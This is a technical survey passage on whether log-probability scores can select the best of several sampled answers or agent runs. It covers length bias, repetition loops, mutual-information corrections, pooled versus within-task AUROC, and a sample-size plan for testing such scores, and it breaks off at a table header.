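*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) compared the mean and the sum of log-probabilities as scores for single answers. The model, Codex, wrote one Python function from a description, and unit tests determined whether it worked. Choosing the sample with the highest mean was better than choosing at random, while choosing by the sum could be slightly worse than random.

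With the best version of Codex, a single sample solved 37.7% of the 164 problems. Choosing the sample with the highest mean log-probability out of 100 solved 44.5%, and at least one of the 100 samples worked for 77.5% of the problems. Ranking by the mean therefore closed about a sixth of the gap between a random pick and a perfect one. *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution* (2022) used the mean as a baseline because the sum typically favours short programs.

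A model that writes a single function gets no error messages and can't repeat a failing command, so these results are relevant to run A but hardly to run C.

### Generic replies and the mutual-information correction

Dividing by length doesn't correct for answers that score well because they fit almost any situation. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a dialogue model on 20 million exchanges from film subtitles. When the input was "what is your name?", the reply "I don't know" scored a mean of −0.91, compared with −1.55 for "My name is Robert". For "How old are you?", "I don't know" scored −0.79 and "Twenty-five" scored −1.64.

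Their correction subtracts the probability that the reply would have without the message. For a message *S* and a reply *T*, the score is

$$\log p(T\mid S) - \lambda \log p(T),$$

where λ sets how strongly to penalise generic replies. When λ is 1, this is the (pointwise) mutual information of the two, which measures how much more likely the reply becomes once the message is known. By Bayes' rule, it ranks replies to a given message in the same order as

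$$(1-\lambda)\log p(T\mid S) + \lambda \log p(S\mid T).$$

In this second form, a reply scores well if it is likely given the message and the message is easy to guess from it. A reply like "I don't know" scores lower because the question is hard to guess from it.

The subtraction penalises fluent text as well as generic text, so the system tended to choose ungrammatical replies. To counter this, Li and colleagues applied the penalty only to the first few words. They also had to add a separate reward for length. On Twitter conversations, BLEU rose from 4.31 to 4.86 with the subtraction and to 5.22 with the second form. The replies also contained a larger share of distinct word pairs.

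For code, Chen, Tworek and colleagues tested the reverse direction alone, using a second model to estimate how likely the description was given the program. Picking programs this way was better than picking at random but worse than picking by the mean score. *Lightweight reranking for language model generations* (2023) describes combining both directions as the state of the art at the time for ranking code samples.

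The same idea could apply to an agent, with the task as the message and the actions as the reply. In the shoe example, the search for "waterproof black blue sneakers" had a log-probability of −1.65. Without the shopping request, its log-probability might be −20, so the search would gain about 18 points (with λ at 1). Opening the next page of results might have a log-probability of −0.2 with the request and −0.5 without it, so it would gain only 0.3. Routine actions would then count for almost nothing, even if there were many of them.

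Nobody seems to have published a test of this correction for choosing among agent runs. It would be harder to apply there than in dialogue because, after the first search, the store's pages and the agent's own reasoning reveal much of the task even if the request is hidden. The log-ratio between a trained model and its base model, discussed in the previous section, is a related correction, but Zhu and colleagues used it to analyse runs, not to select them.

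### Repetition raises its own probability

Run C scores well because the repeated command has become easy to predict. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) describes this effect in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The probability of a repeated phrase rose with each repetition for the vast majority of the phrases tested, including random ones. Token probabilities stayed high while beam search repeated the same sentence, whereas they jump up and down in text written by people. With a beam of 32, GPT-2 fell into such loops, as in run C, and with a beam of 64 or more it tended to stop immediately, as in run A.

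Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured how repetition affects token probabilities by copying a sentence up to 100 times into the context of a 750-million-parameter model. After one copy, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. Their probabilities rose almost steadily with further copies, then levelled off. The rise was faster for sentences that were more probable to begin with, so a model is especially likely to get stuck repeating its own most predictable sentences.

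The first step of a repetitive stretch can still have a low probability. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) studied translations that copy the source sentence. The first copied word has a low probability, so a narrow beam rarely starts copying, but a beam wide enough to include that word can find a copy with a high total probability. The minimum word probability would reflect the unlikely first word, which a mean over all the words would dilute.

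### Loops, safe commands and early exits in agents

Agents fail more often in runs where they get stuck in a loop. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, define a loop as a tool call repeated with the same arguments that returns the same observation. They tested six models on CodeGym, a set of tasks that require many tool calls, and replaced older parts of the history with a summary. On average, 59.5% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 48% and 12%. Harder tasks may explain part of this gap, because they can cause both loops and failures.

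In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025), repeated actions also correlated strongly with failure, especially for two of the three agents. Successful runs more often switched to a different kind of action, for example from locating a bug to proposing a fix. Such a switch is probably harder to predict than another step of the same kind, so it may lower the run's mean score. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) describes an agent that often used up its moves on a mechanical puzzle by repeating short sequences of actions. When the experimenters randomly corrupted some of its observations, it repeated itself less, and moderate corruption was associated with more solved puzzles.

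Loops raise the log-probability of plain text, but it is less certain that they raise an agent's. Chen, Singh and colleagues took 300 histories from one model, Qwen3-8B, and sampled its next action eight times from each. When the most recent call and its result were visible, the model repeated that call in 3.3% of samples. When they were removed, the share rose to 48.8%. Sampling frequencies estimate probability, so keeping the call visible made an immediate repeat less likely. Xu, Liu and colleagues found the reverse for sentences.

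Loops may still get high scores. Even with its full history, the same model looped in 29.0% of its runs. With summaries, about a quarter of runs repeated a call whose exact text was still in the context. The 3.3% is an average over all situations, and the probability is presumably much higher when the agent gets stuck. It could also rise after the third or fourth repeat, which the experiment didn't measure. Recording the token probabilities throughout each loop would settle the question, but nobody seems to have published such data for agents.

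There is evidence that agents overuse safe commands, though it also doesn't include log-probabilities. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) reports that open models often read files in chunks over a long series of nearly identical actions, sometimes until time ran out. Training on such runs made the models worse, so the researchers discarded any run with three identical actions in a row or at least twenty consecutive file-reading commands. The discarded runs had all passed the tests, so a repetitive run can still succeed.

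The argument that a summed log-probability favors early submission rests on arithmetic and on the analogy with empty translations. An agent that submits after two commands avoids the later tokens that would have lowered its sum. A developer with graded runs could measure in an afternoon how often the run with the best sum among several real attempts is one that gave up.

Developers can find exact loops without probabilities by comparing each call and its result with the earlier ones. Removing the repeats before computing the mean takes away run C's advantage, but only brings it level with run B, so the loop itself is better evidence of failure. Loops are often a symptom of failure rather than its cause. When Chen, Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to avoid loops, the share of tasks with a loop fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but the success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. The larger Qwen3-32B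 gained more, with its success rate rising from 37.7% to 44.8%.

### Confidence after damage to the reasoning

If confidence scores are high because text is fluent and familiar, breaking an argument's logic while leaving its sentences intact should barely change them. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, tested this on single answers to mathematics, science and logic questions. They sampled ten answers per question from each of three small open models and kept the one with the highest confidence, measured by mean log-probability, self-certainty or entropy. Then they damaged the chains of reasoning, or the scoring method, and selected again.

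| Change before scoring | Effect on the accuracy of the selected answers |
|---|---|
| Score each sentence without the earlier sentences | down 0.2 to 2.3 points, depending on the model |
| Hide the question as well | down 0.3 to 3.7 points |
| Shuffle the sentences | from 57.3% to 56.4% with mean log-probability |
| Score with a model of only 0.5 billion parameters | from 57.3% to 55.9% with mean log-probability |
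| Paraphrase each sentence | down 0.2 points with mean log-probability (one model, one benchmark) |
| Keep only the first part of the answer | little change (one model, one benchmark) |

In the last test, answers averaged about 22,000 characters, and the first 5,000 to 10,000 were enough for competitive selection. Mean log-probability did slightly worse when it covered more of the text.

Kim and Kim report an average loss of less than 1% and conclude that the scores mainly reflect local fluency. The direction of the result is believable, but the exact figures are less so because parts of the paper disagree. In one table, Qwen's selected answers are correct on 36% of a set of school mathematics problems, while the detailed results give 96%. The masking figures in the first two rows come from that table, which also gives a drop of 0.2 points for one model where the paper's text gives 6.9. The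 rows on shuffling and on the small scoring model are averages of the detailed results and look more reliable.

The losses may also be small because selecting by confidence barely improves on a random pick, so damaging the reasoning can't lower accuracy much. On the benchmark used for paraphrasing and shortening, about 96% of Qwen's selected answers were right before the damage, so almost any selection method would have looked robust. It is more informative to compare the gain over a random pick before and after the damage.

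Kim and Kim also propose a corrected score that closely resembles Li and colleagues' subtraction. It is the ordinary confidence minus half the confidence computed without the question and the earlier sentences. In the paper's detailed comparison, the corrected score selected slightly worse answers than plain self-certainty on all five benchmarks (for example, 64.1% against 65.5% on MATH-500), although the paper's text reports a small improvement. Mutual information may work better for avoiding generic replies such as "I don't know" than for testing reasoning.

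The equivalent experiment for agents would be to shuffle the steps of a run or hide its observations before scoring it. Observations could make agents' scores more sensitive to logic, because a competent model should assign a low probability to an action that ignores an error message. No study appears to have run this experiment.

### When the shortest attempt is the best

Preferring short runs sometimes helps. *DTS* (Xu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on single answers to competition mathematics problems. Its method starts new branches at points where a few different next tokens are plausible, develops all the branches in parallel and returns the first one to finish. This was more accurate than choosing the reasoning trace with the highest length-normalised log-probability in all eight comparisons, which covered four small models and two exams of 30 problems each. The margins ranged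 from 2 to 16 percentage points, and average accuracy was 45.9% against 37.4%.

One reason may be how these models were trained to reason. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, divides the reward or penalty for each answer by the answer's length. A correct answer of 200 tokens therefore gets five times as much reward per token as a correct answer of 1,000 tokens, and a wrong answer of 200 tokens gets five times as much penalty per token as a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens. Over time, this makes the model's correct answers shorter and its wrong answers longer.

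Loops probably also contribute. On one of the exams, 27% of the smallest DeepSeek model's ordinary attempts used up the whole token budget, which Xu, Lou and colleagues count as repetition. Returning the first trace to finish excludes most of these attempts, while choosing by mean score may favour them.

Xu, Lou and colleagues also sampled 100 traces per problem and found that accuracy fell as length increased. That is weaker evidence by itself, because hard problems produce both long traces and wrong answers. The head-to-head comparison avoids this weakness because both methods choose among traces for the same problem.

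If short attempts are usually better, a summed score will select good ones even if the probabilities contribute nothing. Any test of the sum should therefore include a baseline that always picks the shortest attempt. If that baseline does equally well, the log-probabilities haven't added anything.

It is harder to say whether short runs are better for agents. In the CodeGym tests, Qwen3-8B's runs with loops averaged 10.5 more actions than those without and failed more often. This suggests that short runs are better, but the comparison mixes easy and hard tasks. Finishing is also weaker evidence of success for an agent than for a model solving a mathematics problem, whose finished trace normally contains an answer. Choosing the first run to finish would select Run A, for example. For a coding agent, a fairer baseline would be the shortest run among those that changed the code and ran the tests.

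## Testing whether the score separates good and bad attempts at the same task

A score that is useless for choosing among attempts at the same task can still easily pass a test that pools graded runs from many tasks and checks whether successful runs tend to score higher than failed ones.

### How pooling hides the problem

Suppose an agent attempts an easy task ten times and a hard task ten times. The easy runs all have mean scores near −0.05, and nine of them succeed. The hard runs all have mean scores near −0.20, and one succeeds. Within each task, the score is unrelated to success. The pooled AUROC compares each of the ten successful runs with each of the ten failed runs, which gives 100 pairs.

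| Successful run | Failed run | Pairs | Pairs in which the success scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | Hard task | 81 | 81 |
| Easy task | Easy task | 9 | 4.5 on average |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 | 4.5 on average |
| Hard task | Easy task | 1 | 0 |
| All | All | 100 | 90 |

The pooled AUROC is therefore 0.90, even though the score only reflects which task is easier. If the developer keeps the highest-scoring run on each task, the chance of success is 90% on the easy task and 10% on the hard one, the same as for a random pick. A perfect selector would succeed on both, because each task has at least one successful run.

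Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, use nearly the same example and write the pooled figure as a weighted average:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{N_{\text{same}}A_{\text{same}} + N_{\text{diff}}A_{\text{diff}}}{N_{\text{same}} + N_{\text{diff}}}.$$

Here $A_{\text{same}}$ is the share of same-task pairs in which the success scores higher, $A_{\text{diff}}$ is that share for pairs from different tasks, and the *N*s count the pairs. In the example, the share is 0.5 for the 18 same-task pairs and 0.988 for the 82 different-task pairs. Same-task pairs affect the pooled AUROC even less when there are more tasks. With fifty easy and fifty hard tasks of this kind, they would make up 0.36% of all pairs, so ranking all of them correctly instead of half would raise the pooled AUROC by less than 0.002.

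Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in real data, but for single answers rather than agent runs. Five reasoning models answered each question from two mathematics exams and a science test many times. When each correct answer was paired with each incorrect one, an average of 99% of the pairs came from different questions. One of the better scores was the gap between the log-probabilities of the most likely and the twentieth most likely token, averaged over the answer. It ranked the correct answer higher in 80.1% of pairs from different questions but in only 58.3% of pairs from the same question, and its pooled AUROC was 0.799. The average log-probability of the most likely token at each position, which is more similar to the mean score, had an AUROC of only 0.528 within questions.

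A well-calibrated score can still be poor at picking the correct answer to a question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a score that equals the model's success rate on each question. It is perfectly calibrated, but it can't separate two answers to the same question because both get the same score. In the paper's tests of single answers from nine models, the best-calibrated of four confidence measures was the least useful for choosing an answer. It ranked the correct answer higher in 52.2% of same-question pairs, compared with 59.0% for length-normalised probability, which had the worst calibration.

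Pooling several benchmarks creates a similar problem. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) tested predictions of which tasks would be solved. Giving every task the average difficulty of its benchmark produced an AUROC of 0.806, although this can't distinguish between tasks within a benchmark. Even giving every task the same difficulty produced 0.715.

### Probability and correctness at four levels

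The most thorough study of this distinction is by Zenn and Geiping, who looked at single answers. They tested 14 models, the base and post-trained versions of seven: four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, two Qwen2.5 models and Olmo 3. Post-training teaches a base model, which has only learned to predict text, to follow instructions.

The models answered up to 500 prompts from each of six datasets: MATH500 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU (only the algebra, anatomy and astronomy questions), MedQA (medical exams), HumanEval (short programs) and IFEval (instructions about the form of an answer).

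Zenn and Geiping generated answers with eight decoding methods, which are procedures for turning the model's probabilities into text. Low-temperature sampling, top-*k*, top-*p* and ε-sampling (which drops every token below a fixed probability) favour likely tokens one position at a time. Beam search and best-of-N selection search for the single most probable answer, and two forms of power sampling favour answers that are more probable as a whole. They then compared summed log-probability with correctness at four levels.

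| Comparison | Held fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts in a dataset | Model, decoding method and its settings | Mostly positive correlation |
| Different settings of one method | Model, dataset and method | Answers become more probable, but accuracy falls about as often as it rises |
| Different methods | Model and dataset | More probable answers are not reliably more accurate |
| Different answers to one prompt | Model, prompt and method | Correlations centre on zero, except on MATH500 |

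Across prompts, the correlation depended on the dataset and the model family but hardly at all on the decoding method. It was strongest on MATH500, where it was nearly perfect for the largest Qwen3 base model. This figure overstates how well log-probability predicts whether an individual answer is correct, because Zenn and Geiping sorted the answers into ten equal groups by log-probability and correlated the groups' average log-probability with their accuracy. If accuracy rose steadily from 45% in the lowest group to 55% in the highest, the correlation could be close to 1, but the AUROC would be only about 0.54. Rank correlations over individual answers were less extreme but showed the same pattern across datasets.

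IFEval was the main exception. Base models consistently had negative correlations there, so the answers they assigned higher probability were less likely to follow the instructions. Post-trained models had small positive correlations. Zenn and Geiping suggest that base models were trained on few examples of instruction following, or that they can't distinguish a likely continuation from one that also obeys the formatting rules. Length is a less plausible explanation, because dividing the scores by length barely changed the rank correlations across prompts. When an agent's task has an unusual constraint, such as a customer's request to keep the original payment method, the most probable run might ignore it.

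The within-dataset correlation also tended to be stronger where the model was more accurate. Across all combinations of model, dataset and method, its correlation with accuracy was 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones. Zenn and Geiping conclude that a model may need reasonable accuracy before it can improve by training on its own most probable answers. However, the results cluster by dataset, so a few datasets may account for much of the trend.

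Choosing the best of several answers requires a score that can rank answers to the same prompt, and log-probability did this poorly. For each prompt, Zenn and Geiping sampled 32 answers at a temperature of 0.25 and calculated the rank correlation between log-probability and correctness. The correlations were spread evenly around zero, except on MATH500, where their average was positive. They were somewhat higher for prompts that the model usually answered correctly, but overlapped heavily with those for other prompts. With 32 answers per prompt, chance alone would give correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.18, so the spread doesn't show that the score works for some prompts and misleads for others. The low temperature may also have weakened the correlations by making the answers to each prompt more alike.

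These weak correlations probably explain why, in tests with Qwen3 models on three datasets, counting every sampled answer equally was often more accurate than weighting the votes by probability. Taubenfeld and colleagues instead found that weighting ten answers per question by length-normalised probability was as accurate as counting 14.6 answers equally. They tuned the strength of the weights for each model on separate questions, so a weak signal could have a small influence. If the weights are untuned sequence probabilities, a difference of 10 in summed log-probability makes one answer count about 22,000 times as much as another, so the vote effectively selects the most probable answer.

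### How agent runs may differ

The answers in Zenn and Geiping's tests had at most 3,072 tokens, and the main tests left out models that reason at length before answering. The models also received no new input while writing. An agent receives new observations at every step, which could make the score either more or less useful for comparing attempts at the same task.

The score could help separate good and bad attempts at the same task because observations expose mistakes. Two attempts at a software task begin with the same description, but after a bad edit one agent faces an error message that the other never sees. If that agent's probability is then spread over more possible actions, its score falls. Attempts at one task can therefore differ greatly in the difficulty of the situations they reach, so the argument that harder situations lower the score applies to some extent within tasks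 as well as across them.

On the other hand, an agent can recover. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied web-research agents that often switched from one line of search to another. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, 86.8% of runs contained at least one switch. The agents' stated confidence was almost uncorrelated with success before the last switch, and became more informative over the next five steps. This was also true among tasks of similar difficulty. If log-probabilities behave similarly, averaging them over a whole run will include many steps that no longer matter. Coding agents may be different, because their commands leave lasting changes. On command-line tasks, stated confidence halfway through a run predicted success with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78, depending on the model.

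Where the signal appears also matters for single answers. Zhou and colleagues found that the first part of an answer indicated how hard the question was but was almost no help in judging whether that particular answer was right. The end was more useful for choosing among answers to the same question. An agent's last step or final message is therefore worth scoring separately.

Many agent studies can't show whether log-probability separates good and bad attempts at the same task. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.70 for log-probability on interactive coding tasks, but its agents attempted each task only once. Li and colleagues ran each web-research task eight times but calculated AUROC across all tasks in a benchmark, so their figures mix comparisons between attempts at the same task with comparisons between different tasks.

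*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) measures prediction across tasks and within the same task separately, but it uses confidence that the agent states as a number instead of log-probability. A small Qwen agent played ALFWorld and estimated its chance of success at every step. Over the first three steps, the AUROC was 0.825 using each task's average confidence and 0.606 when comparing attempts at the same task. Hathidara then trained the agent to match its confidence to the outcomes. All four versions of the training improved the pooled AUROC, but none detectably improved the within-task AUROC. In TextWorld, another set of text games, the within-task AUROC showed some early improvement.

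### A test for one's own agent

Whether log-probability separates good and bad attempts at the same task may depend on the agent and the kind of task, so a developer who wants to use it to select runs should test it on runs with known outcomes.

The test starts with several runs at each task, all with the same model, prompt and sampling settings. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026) used 16 runs at each problem in SWE-bench Verified to test a different selection signal. Only tasks with mixed outcomes, meaning at least one success and one failure, can reveal whether a score helps to choose. If the true success rate at a task is *p*, then *n* independent runs have mixed outcomes with probability

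$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n.$$

For a task that the agent solves 90% of the time, this is 34% with four runs, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen.

Next, the developer calculates an AUROC separately for each mixed task. For task *k*, with $m$ successful runs scoring $s_i$ and $n$ failed runs scoring $f_j$, it is

$$A_k = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbf{1}[s_i > f_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}[s_i = f_j]\Big),$$

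where the bracketed conditions count as 1 when they hold and 0 otherwise. If three of eight runs succeed, there are 15 pairs, and a score that ranks 9 of them correctly has an AUROC of 0.6 at that task. The result of the test is the average of $A_k$ over tasks. Zhou and colleagues and Hathidara weight tasks equally, whereas Taubenfeld and colleagues weight them by their number of pairs, which gives more influence to tasks with balanced outcomes. Equal weights fit selection better, since the developer picks one run per task.

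The error bars should come from resampling tasks, not runs. Runs of the same task share its difficulty and quirks, so treating them as independent makes the error bars too narrow. With 80 mixed tasks, the developer draws 80 of them at random with replacement, averages their AUROCs, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of these averages is the 95% confidence interval. To compare two scores, the developer uses the same draws for both and computes the interval for the difference between their average AUROCs.

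Along with AUROC, the developer should report how often the highest-scoring run succeeds over all tasks, including those where every run succeeds or every run fails. Selection depends on that run, and AUROC can be high even when it fails. Suppose the highest-scoring of eight runs is a failed one that got stuck in a loop, the next four succeed, and the last three fail. The AUROC is 0.75, but the selected run fails.

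Three baselines help to interpret these figures.

- **Random choice** has an AUROC of 0.5, and its expected success rate is simply the average success rate of the runs at each task. If that is 50%, pass@8 is 80% and the selected runs succeed 56% of the time, the score has closed a fifth of the gap.
- **The shortest run** is the one with the fewest tokens or, for agents that sometimes quit early, the shortest one that did the minimum amount of work.
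- **Step count** ranks runs with fewer steps higher, however many tokens they contain.

The length of a run can be a strong predictor of whether it fails. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) cites a comparison of coding agents in which longer and more variable runs were often associated with failure. In Hathidara's ALFWorld test, ranking steps only by how early they came gave a within-task AUROC of 0.750 over whole runs, compared with 0.651 for the agent's stated confidence. This worked because failed runs tended to last longer and so contributed more late steps.

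Hathidara also tested log-probability itself on recorded runs, using one run per game and labelling every step with its run's outcome. Log-probability had a pooled AUROC of 0.706 in ALFWorld, 0.593 in TextWorld and 0.762 in WebShop. A simple predictor based on the step's position and the length of its text did better in all three, with 0.769, 0.849 and 0.858 respectively.

If the score and the length baselines perform about equally, the developer can repeat the test using only pairs of runs at the same task whose lengths differ by less than, say, 10%. An AUROC that stays above 0.5 on these pairs is better evidence that the probabilities add information beyond length. The error bars will be wider because there are fewer pairs.

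Choosing the score before looking at the results also matters. A developer can use the sum, mean or minimum of the log-probabilities, include or exclude reasoning, and score the whole run or only the last step, which already gives twelve versions. If twelve independent scores were all no better than chance and each average AUROC had a standard error of 0.05, the highest would typically be about 0.58. The developer can avoid this problem by comparing the versions on half of the tasks and testing only the best one on the other half.

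### How many mixed tasks the test needs

An AUROC of 0.6 would be a modest but useful result. If four of eight runs succeed and the scores of successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, it raises the chance of picking a success from 50% to about 64%. The number of mixed tasks needed to detect it depends on σ, the standard deviation of the AUROC from task to task. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a true average of 0.6, the number is about

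$$K = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{0.6 - 0.5}\right)^2 = 784\,\sigma^2.$$

Part of σ comes from having only a few runs per task. For an uninformative score, the variance of the AUROC on a task with *m* successes and *n* failures is $(m+n+1)/(12mn)$, and the variance is similar when the true AUROC is 0.6. The table gives the results for eight runs per task, assuming the true AUROC is the same on every task.

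| Outcomes of eight runs | σ | Mixed tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of one kind, 4 of the other | 0.22 | 37 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.22 | 40 |
| 2 and 6 | 0.25 | 49 |
| 1 and 7 | 0.33 | 84 |

A score will work better on some tasks than on others. If the true AUROC varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.15, and every number of successes from one to seven is equally common, σ is about 0.30 and the test needs about 72 mixed tasks. In Hathidara's results, with one confidence value per attempt, the within-task AUROC was 0.658 (95% interval 0.509 to 0.806) across 20 mixed tasks. That interval implies a similar σ of about 0.34, for which the test needs about 90 mixed tasks.

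A developer should therefore plan for 70 to 90 mixed tasks. With only 20 such tasks and a σ of 0.30, the test would fail to detect an AUROC of 0.6 about two times in three. Showing that the score predicts success better than step count does can take many more tasks, because halving the difference to detect quadruples the number needed if the spread stays the same.

The total number of tasks needed depends on how often a task has both successful and failed attempts. In Hathidara's ALFWorld test, 20 of 128 tasks had such mixed outcomes, so finding 70 would require about 450 tasks in all. In the single-answer tests by Zhou and colleagues, about two thirds of the questions had mixed outcomes, so 105 questions would be enough.

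## Picking the most probable of several agent runs

Even a weak score can raise the success rate of an agent that attempts each task more than once. Suppose an agent makes two independent attempts at a task, each with a probability *p* of success. Both succeed with probability *p*², and then either choice is right. Exactly one succeeds with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and then the score picks the right one with probability *A*, the within-task AUROC. The chosen run therefore succeeds with probability

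$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)A.$$

If *p* is 0.4 and *A* is 0.6, this comes to 0.448, compared with 0.40 for a random pick and 0.64 for a perfect pick. With two runs, picking by the score always closes a fraction 2*A* − 1 of the gap between random and perfect picks, which is one fifth here.

With more than two runs, the result also depends on how the scores are distributed. The table assumes that the scores of successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, with *p* and *A* as before.

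| Runs | Random pick | Pick by score | Ceiling (pass@N) | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 45% | 64% | 20% |
| 4 | 40% | 49% | 87% | 19% |
| 8 | 40% | 52% | 98% | 21% |
| 16 | 40% | 56% | nearly 100% | 26% |

Sixteen runs take eight times as much compute as two and add about 11 percentage points to the success rate. The real gain may be smaller, because choosing the highest score favours whatever kind of run gets extreme scores. Suppose one run in twenty is a failed loop, like run C in the section on length, and outscores every normal run. Four runs then include at least one such loop 19% of the time, and sixteen runs 56% of the time, so extra runs can make the selection worse.

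The gain also depends on the tasks. It is largest when *p* is 0.5 and is zero for tasks the agent always or never solves. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), for example, tests selection on five runs of each of 89 command-line tasks, and only 36 of those tasks have both successes and failures.

### Choosing a step or choosing a whole run

A developer can apply a score during a run or after it. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) tests both options with a language model as the judge. In step-level selection, the agent proposes three actions from the same history, and the judge picks the one to execute and add to the history. In run-level selection, the agent makes three full attempts at the task, and the judge picks one of the results. Either method can use log-probability instead of the judge.

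Run-level selection requires running the whole task several times, each in a fresh copy of the environment. Step-level selection generates several proposals at each step but executes only one, which matters when an action, such as a refund, can't be undone. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) describes a version for coding agents that uses less compute, in which a small model scores the agent's first proposal and requests alternatives only when the score falls below a threshold.

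Selecting steps by log-probability makes an agent's behaviour less varied. Suppose that, at the last step of the shoe example, the agent would buy with probability 0.57 and open the product details with probability 0.35. If it samples one action, it opens the details in about a third of its runs. If it samples ten and keeps the most probable, "buy" will almost certainly be among them, so it will hardly ever open the details. Running the agent at temperature 0 would have nearly the same effect without the extra samples.

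Run-level selection keeps this variety until the end. In two or three of eight finished runs, the agent would probably look at the product details. But those runs must then score higher than the others to be selected, and the extra action lowers their summed log-probability.

### Searching for a probable plan

Beam search lies between these two options. Starting from one unfinished run, the agent proposes several actions, each of which continues in its own copy of the environment. The search adds each action's log-probability to its run's total and continues only the *K* runs with the highest totals. This repeats until the surviving runs finish. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) gives likelihood as the standard score for ranking partial sequences and describes variants that use a learned score instead of likelihood or in addition to it.

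Beam search by likelihood has some practical problems for agents. It needs an environment that can be copied or replayed. It also compares runs that stop after three actions with runs that need ten, so it can favor stopping early, just as it can favor empty translations. The surviving runs may also be near-duplicates. In the shoe example, a beam of three could contain three runs that differ only in the word order of the search query and all lead to the same page.

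Researchers used likelihood to choose actions before today's agents existed. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) had a language model write household plans one step at a time, proposing several options for each step. A second model matched each option to the closest action the simulator allowed. The method then chose the option with the best combined score for match quality and mean log-probability.

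*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) presents SayCan, a robot system that chose from a fixed list of skills, such as picking up a sponge. It multiplied the language model's probability for each skill's description by a learned estimate of whether the robot could carry out that skill from its current position. The language model's probability alone might favour picking up a sponge when none was within reach.

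A fixed list of actions also makes probabilities easier to compare. At each token, *JevSpawn* (2026) divides the probability only among tokens that can still lead to a listed action, so a token with no alternative, such as a required bracket or field name, gets a probability of 1 and doesn't affect the score. The paper calls the resulting score a relative preference among actions, "not a probability of execution success".

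*Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) describes the Trajectory Transformer, a model trained to predict recorded sequences of states, actions and rewards from simulated robots. Using beam search to find likely sequences imitated the behaviour in the recordings. Ranking sequences by predicted reward instead allowed the same model to be used for planning, searching for behaviour better than most of what was in the recordings.

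This distinction also applies to language agents. A search for the most probable run finds a typical one, which is useful if the agent typically succeeds. Later work often adds a second signal. *QLASS* (2025) guides an agent's steps by an estimate of the total future reward after each action. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) studies reasoning puzzles, not agents that act in an environment. On two of its three kinds of puzzle, the beam search used for comparison adds a model's yes-or-no judgement of each thought to the thought's log-probability.

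Searching for the most probable plan seems to work best when the plans are short and equal in length. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VLN-Flash* with robots that follow natural-language directions through a building. The robot can move forward, turn left, turn right or stop, and it plans up to four actions before looking again. With so few actions, one pass through the model can score every possible plan.

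For example, suppose the model gives "forward" a probability of 0.5 and "left" 0.4. The most probable next action has a probability of 0.5 after "forward" and 0.9 after "left". Choosing the most probable action at each step starts with "forward" and reaches a joint probability of 0.25, whereas starting with "left" reaches 0.36.

Xie and colleagues compare plans only with others of the same length, so short plans have no advantage. They extend the action-by-action plan while its log-probability leads every alternative by at least a set margin. When the lead falls below the margin, the robot carries out the most probable plan of that length and looks again. In the example, the lead is 0.22 after one action and −0.36 after two, so with a margin of 0.2 the robot carries out the most probable two-action plan, which is to turn left and move forward.

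On two simulated benchmarks, the method raised the success rates of two existing navigation models by up to 2.7 percentage points. A real four-legged robot completed 52 of 60 instructions with the method and 49 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The method also changes how soon the robot looks again, so choosing better plans may not account for the whole gain. These results provide little evidence about fifty-step runs, where the competing runs contain different observations.

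### Soft Self-Consistency

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct early test of choosing a language agent's most probable output, in *Soft Self-Consistency Improves Language Model Agents*. They mainly used CodeLlama-34B, an open model from 2023 that is far weaker than current agents. They compared selection by likelihood with majority voting, known as self-consistency, which picks the most common output.

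Voting counts only exact matches, so for most agents it is a weak alternative to picking the most probable run. The commands `ls -ltr` and `ls -trl` do the same thing but count as different votes. When Wang and colleagues sampled five commands for each request, there was no majority for 86% of requests.

The three tests apply likelihood to different parts of the agent's output. In Bash, the model writes a single command for each request and never sees the result, so this test gives evidence about single answers. In WebShop, the score ranks whole shopping runs. In ALFWorld, the agent samples several actions at every step and executes the one with the highest score. That score covers the action but not the reasoning before it. The table gives success rates averaged over three repetitions.

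| | Bash | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
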